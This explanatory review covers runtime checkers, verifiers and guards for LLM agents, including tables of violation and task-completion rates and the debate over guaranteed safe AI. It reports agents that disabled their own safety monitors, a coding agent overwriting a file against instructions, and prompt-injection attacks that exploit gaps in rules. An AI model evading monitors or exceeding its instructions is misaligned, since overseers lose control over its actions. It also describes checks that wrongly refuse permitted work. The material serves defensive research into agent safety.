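An outside check adds little if the tool already enforces the same rule. In the shop version of the test, many tools already reject forbidden orders. When Reddy and colleagues added their own checks, success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, and they attribute it mostly to a coding mistake in one of the checks. They also looked for a second kind of work where their checks would help. The nearest candidate was WorkBench, a set of office tasks, but only one of five checks was ever triggered, because the tasks seldom led a model to break a rule. This result doesn't show that office agents need no checks, since real offices also deal with customers who invent reasons for a refund.

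A finished software change, like an itinerary, can wait for approval, but the commands an agent runs while writing it take effect immediately. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces the written instructions given to coding agents, gives an example of an agent that overwrote an existing file despite instructions not to. Coding agents may also be able to edit whatever checks them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened the systems monitoring them during internal coding jobs. This is a good reason to run a checker where the agent cannot access it.

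### Approving a plan or a single action

In the strictest design, the checker must approve the whole plan before any action is carried out. The agent submits every action with its details, and the checker applies the actions in order to a copy of the current records, testing the rules at each step. If the plan passes, an ordinary program carries out exactly those actions, and any change needs a new approval.

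Checking one action at a time doesn't require a complete plan, but it finds some faults too late. For M-T-G, booking the museum for ten o'clock breaks no rule. The check fails only at the tower, when the agent has already paid for the museum. In a stricter version, a solver checks before each booking whether it would still leave a feasible plan that includes everything the traveller insists on. If she insists on the tower, no feasible plan starts with the museum, so the first booking fails the check.

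*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules about an agent's individual actions. Each rule has a triggering event, some conditions and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who may be the user's son or a new colleague. The rule applies just before any transfer and requires the agent to ask the user first if the recipient isn't a verified family member. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the language model reconsider.

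The choice of response greatly affects how much work gets done. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared several responses using agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while attackers tried to make the agents misuse their tools, for example by planting instructions in text the agents read.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
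| Block the action | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0.0% | 63.3% |

Asking the agent for a new plan is the same idea as the feedback loop for itineraries. This method alone let some attacks through, because the agent could still carry out the unsafe action after the warning.

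### Checking again when the world changes

A plan that passed in the morning may no longer work in the afternoon. One safeguard is to note each record's version number when the agent reads it and block the action if the number has since changed. If the museum adds a photograph to its entry after the traveller accepts T-M-G, the version number changes and the agent can't book, even though the visit is still possible. If the museum instead moves its last start to 10:30, the number also changes, but T-M-G no longer works. Checking the opening hours when booking distinguishes the two cases.

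Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested guards on sixteen operations in computer systems, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. Another program changed something just before each action took effect. In the 1,600 trials where the change was harmless, a guard that reacted to any change anywhere blocked every action, one that compared the version of the relevant record blocked 80%, and one that tested the safety conditions themselves blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe action that the written conditions covered.

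The check and the action have to be a single database operation. When the program checked first and acted in a separate step, 45.5% of the trials ended in an unsafe action, the same share as with no check, because the data changed between the two steps. The combined operation took about 0.19 milliseconds.

The version number should also come from the system's own record of what the agent read. When the models supplied it instead, 43.7% of Phi-4-mini's proposals gave a different number from the one it had seen, and 14.7% of the decisions based on its proposals let an unsafe action through. The same problem occurs when an itinerary states the wrong price for a museum.

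### Requiring a proof

An agent can also submit a proof with its plan, as a solver submits a certificate with its answer. For a trip, the proof might show that the bookings will stay within budget even if every unsettled price turns out to be the highest listed.

VeriGuard requires the proof at an earlier stage. A language model turns a written safety request into a policy function $p$, the code that will allow or refuse actions. It also writes conditions that the function must satisfy. A program verifier then tries to prove

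$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

This means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold when the function starts, it finishes and the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold afterwards. For a refund rule, $C_{\text{post}}$ could be that the function has not approved a refund for a used ticket. The proof is needed only once, and after that each action requires only running the function.

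The proof doesn't cover two steps. A language model wrote the conditions, so they can contain the same errors as a formalised trip request, and Miculicich and colleagues say that the user has to validate them. At run time, another model call extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text and can get them wrong. In the VeriGuard experiments, the attack success rate had already fallen to 0% before the proof step was added, so the results don't show that the proof made the agents safer. Asking a language model to judge each action also stopped every attack, but the agents then completed only 40.2% of their tasks, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard.

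### Violations prevented and time added

Somebody still has to write the rules. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, have a language model extract them from a company's policy document. Ordinary programs then repair or discard faulty rules, and the remaining ones decide on every tool call without further help from a model. The table compares results with and without checks:

| Checks and setting | Violations | Tasks completed | Time per check |
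|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, household robot | From 0–78.57% of hazardous tasks, depending on the hazard, to 0% | Safe tasks only: 58.62% to 54.26% | About 1 ms |
| Miculicich and colleagues, agents under attack | 51.9% to 0% of attacks | 42.1% to 63.3% | Includes a model call |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | Not reported as a rate | 29.6% to 42.0% | No model call |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | 66.3% to 2.6% of changes to records | 39.2% to 47.6% | Microseconds |
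| Yu and colleagues, shop | 30.8% to 6.9% of changes to records | 52.4% to 50.2% | Microseconds |

Checks can increase the number of completed tasks because a forbidden booking often counts as a failure in the airline test, and refusing it gives the model another chance. With the checks of Yu and colleagues, the gain on a single attempt could be due to chance, but the agent was clearly more likely to succeed on two, three or four attempts in a row. The agent also made fewer changes to airline records, 116 instead of 353. About two-thirds of the original changes had broken a rule, so much of that reduction was intended.

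Wang and colleagues also report that their rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code, but their detailed results are less impressive. The agent tried to run code 422 times in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The share is over 90% excluding 58 programs, from two categories, that turned out not to contain the fault in question. The researchers judged another 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one in six flags was a false alarm.

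Checks are rarely too slow unless a language model takes part in them. AgentSpec's rules for code took 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate, while the agent took 25.4 seconds on average. A complete run of *VIGIL* takes 4.38 seconds, but most of that is a single model call that translates the instructions into rules, which can be stored and reused. The solver check takes 0.27 seconds. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports less than a millisecond per check. Its checker reached the same verdict on all 2,975 tool calls whether it examined them before execution, in a simulation, or afterwards. By contrast, when Yu and colleagues rebuilt a rival system in which a language model reads the whole conversation before every change, runs took 74% longer on average.

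Most of these rules were written with knowledge of the test, an advantage that rules in ordinary use wouldn't have. Wang and colleagues based theirs on the test's descriptions of the risks, and Reddy and colleagues tested their checks on the tasks they had in view when writing them. The airline results of Yu and colleagues are better evidence, because their rules came from a policy document that the benchmark's designers had written for other purposes. But they counted violations using a hand-written list of 16 clauses, so their figures would miss violations of any other clause.

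### Rules that refuse the wrong things

A check always gives the same answer to the same question, but that answer can be consistently wrong. Reddy and colleagues examined their five checks individually and found that all 161 of the cancellation rule's refusals were correct, compared with only 2 of the baggage rule's 42. Removing the cancellation rule made the agent less successful, while removing any of the other four made it more successful. Those four may still be worth having if breaking the rules would have serious consequences, but each should be tested separately before anyone relies on it.

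Rules written by a language model can block actions they should allow. Yu and colleagues describe how the instruction to authenticate a user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could get started. Another rule required the customer's approval just to look up a flight's status. Their programs catch such faults by testing, for example, whether a rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy it. Without these tests, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules would not have worked. A much larger model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

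A rule can pass all these tests and still misstate the policy. One of the finished airline rules refused customers with basic economy tickets cabin upgrades, although the policy allows them. Other cases depend on interpretation. The policy requires a customer's confirmation before a change but doesn't specify whether one "yes" covers several changes announced together. The agent without checks broke the rules in 66.3% of its changes to airline records if each change needs its own confirmation, and in 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several.

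Wrong refusals did the most harm in tasks that resemble office work. In AgentDojo, another test, agents handle messages, calendars, travel and bank payments while exposed to hidden instructions meant to mislead them. The checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by up to 76 percentage points in some parts of the test. Yu and colleagues trace nearly all of this drop to one cause, which can be seen when a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The bank rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so it blocks payment to the account number in the bill. The rule cannot distinguish that number from an attacker's account number planted in the same file. A booking agent has less trouble with this because most of what it acts on comes from the customer or the airline's database.

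### Mistakes, intentions and missing rules

A checker examines what an agent does, so the reason for a violation doesn't matter. The routes from the route-planning model that learned to go slightly over the distance limit would have been rejected in the same way if it had broken the limit on purpose. A customer can't get around the checker by lying either, as long as the facts are in the database. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Reddy and colleagues report that the agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with checks and in at most one of 16 without them.

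A clean record reveals little about what an agent is trying to do, because it shows only that the agent broke none of the stated rules. An agent can cause harm without breaking any of them. When Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their safety conditions didn't cover, the guard that had stopped every listed hazard missed all five.

In Yu and colleagues' bank tests, no money reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks (2.8%) the agent sent a payment the user hadn't asked for to someone the user had paid before, which the rules allowed. This rose to 4.9% when the researchers wrote attacks with knowledge of the rules. The numbers are too small to prove much, but one would expect an increase, because an attacker who knows the rules can look for gaps in them, while a mistake falls into a gap only by accident. A checker that catches nearly all honest mistakes may therefore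 catch a smaller share of deliberate harm.

### What a sound critic promises

Kambhampati and colleagues propose a framework in which the critics that test hard constraints must be sound, meaning that they never accept a plan that breaks the constraints they test. This requirement is weaker than a guarantee that the plan is safe. Language models may judge only softer matters such as style. Kambhampati and colleagues compare the framework with NASA's mission planning, where people and programs each issue a "no objection" certificate that clears the plan only from their own point of view.

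One objection is that a sound critic needs an accurate description of the domain, and for much office work nobody has one. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a language model can help an expert write the description, which is needed only once per domain. The work with compiled airline rules supports the claim that a model can help, but the wrongly refused upgrades show that the expert's review matters.

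They also warn against confusing acting with planning. An agent that can call a booking tool may not be able to find a series of calls that achieves its goal, and a rule that blocks bad calls doesn't supply that series. In one of the airline tasks, Reddy and colleagues' checks repeatedly blocked the agent's requests. The agent kept trying, but it failed the task all five times.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

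Some researchers want guarantees about the consequences of an AI system's actions, a much more ambitious goal than checking those actions against a list of rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that such a guarantee needs three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the four-sight day, the travel times and opening hours are the world model, the return deadline is part of the specification, and the checker is the verifier.

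Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can write adequate world models for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson points out that proofs apply to symbols, and the physical world may not match them. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their checks did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

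Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body of some 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The starting data would be missing too, since mapping a millionth of one human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the proposal would require what he estimates as something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

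Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can give limits instead of exact values, and that a guarantee based on those limits holds as long as reality stays within them. Agustín Martínez Suñé adds that the specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

The four-sight day shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. T-M-G gets the traveller back ten minutes early. If each of its four journeys may take up to two minutes longer than the time in the table, she is still certain to be back on time, even without knowing the exact traffic. If each journey may take up to three minutes longer, T-M-G could make her two minutes late, and the best guaranteed plan is K-M-G, with 115 points. If each may take up to ten minutes longer, the best guaranteed plan is T-K-G, with 95. If delays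 have no upper limit, the only guaranteed plan is to stay at the hotel.

The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can find limits that are both reliable and narrow enough to be useful. For bus journeys, one can set a limit by measuring a few thousand journeys and adding a margin. For a new virus in a human body, nobody has proposed a limit that would rule out harm without ruling out most of the sequences that researchers need. One commenter on Ammann's post called the claim that useful limits are feasible "risible". Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with just three extra springs, yet the robot beat most human players. This is good evidence that simple models can be useful, but Ammann acknowledges that this one had no certified limit on its errors.

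Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs. If measurements differ from what the world model predicts, a simpler and more cautious program takes over. The guarantee then only has to cover a short period, long enough to ensure that the cautious program can still recover the situation. For the traveller, this would mean checking before each stop that she can still get back to the hotel in time. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring helps check that. The same commenter approves of monitoring but wrongly argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring works less well when harm appears only after it is too late to recover, as with the release of a virus.

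The two sides also disagree about how much AI can help. Ammann expects it to make world models faster to build. Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but points out that experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying models, so AI at the level of a human expert might not make a decisive difference. AI's progress in mathematics therefore doesn't answer Dickson's objection, which is about modelling. Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that a proof describes that particular machine, with no hidden defects or alterations. This is much less of a problem for an airline that runs its own booking rules, because it can inspect the code and the database.

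A reader commented that Dickson's essay argues against a stronger proposal than the one actually made, which was to build machines that provably can't produce certain known pathogens. Proving that doesn't require simulating a human body. The correction is fair, and the narrower proposal is far more practical. But a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed would still pass the check, just as a travel plan with a late visit to the market passes when nobody has written down the market's closing time.
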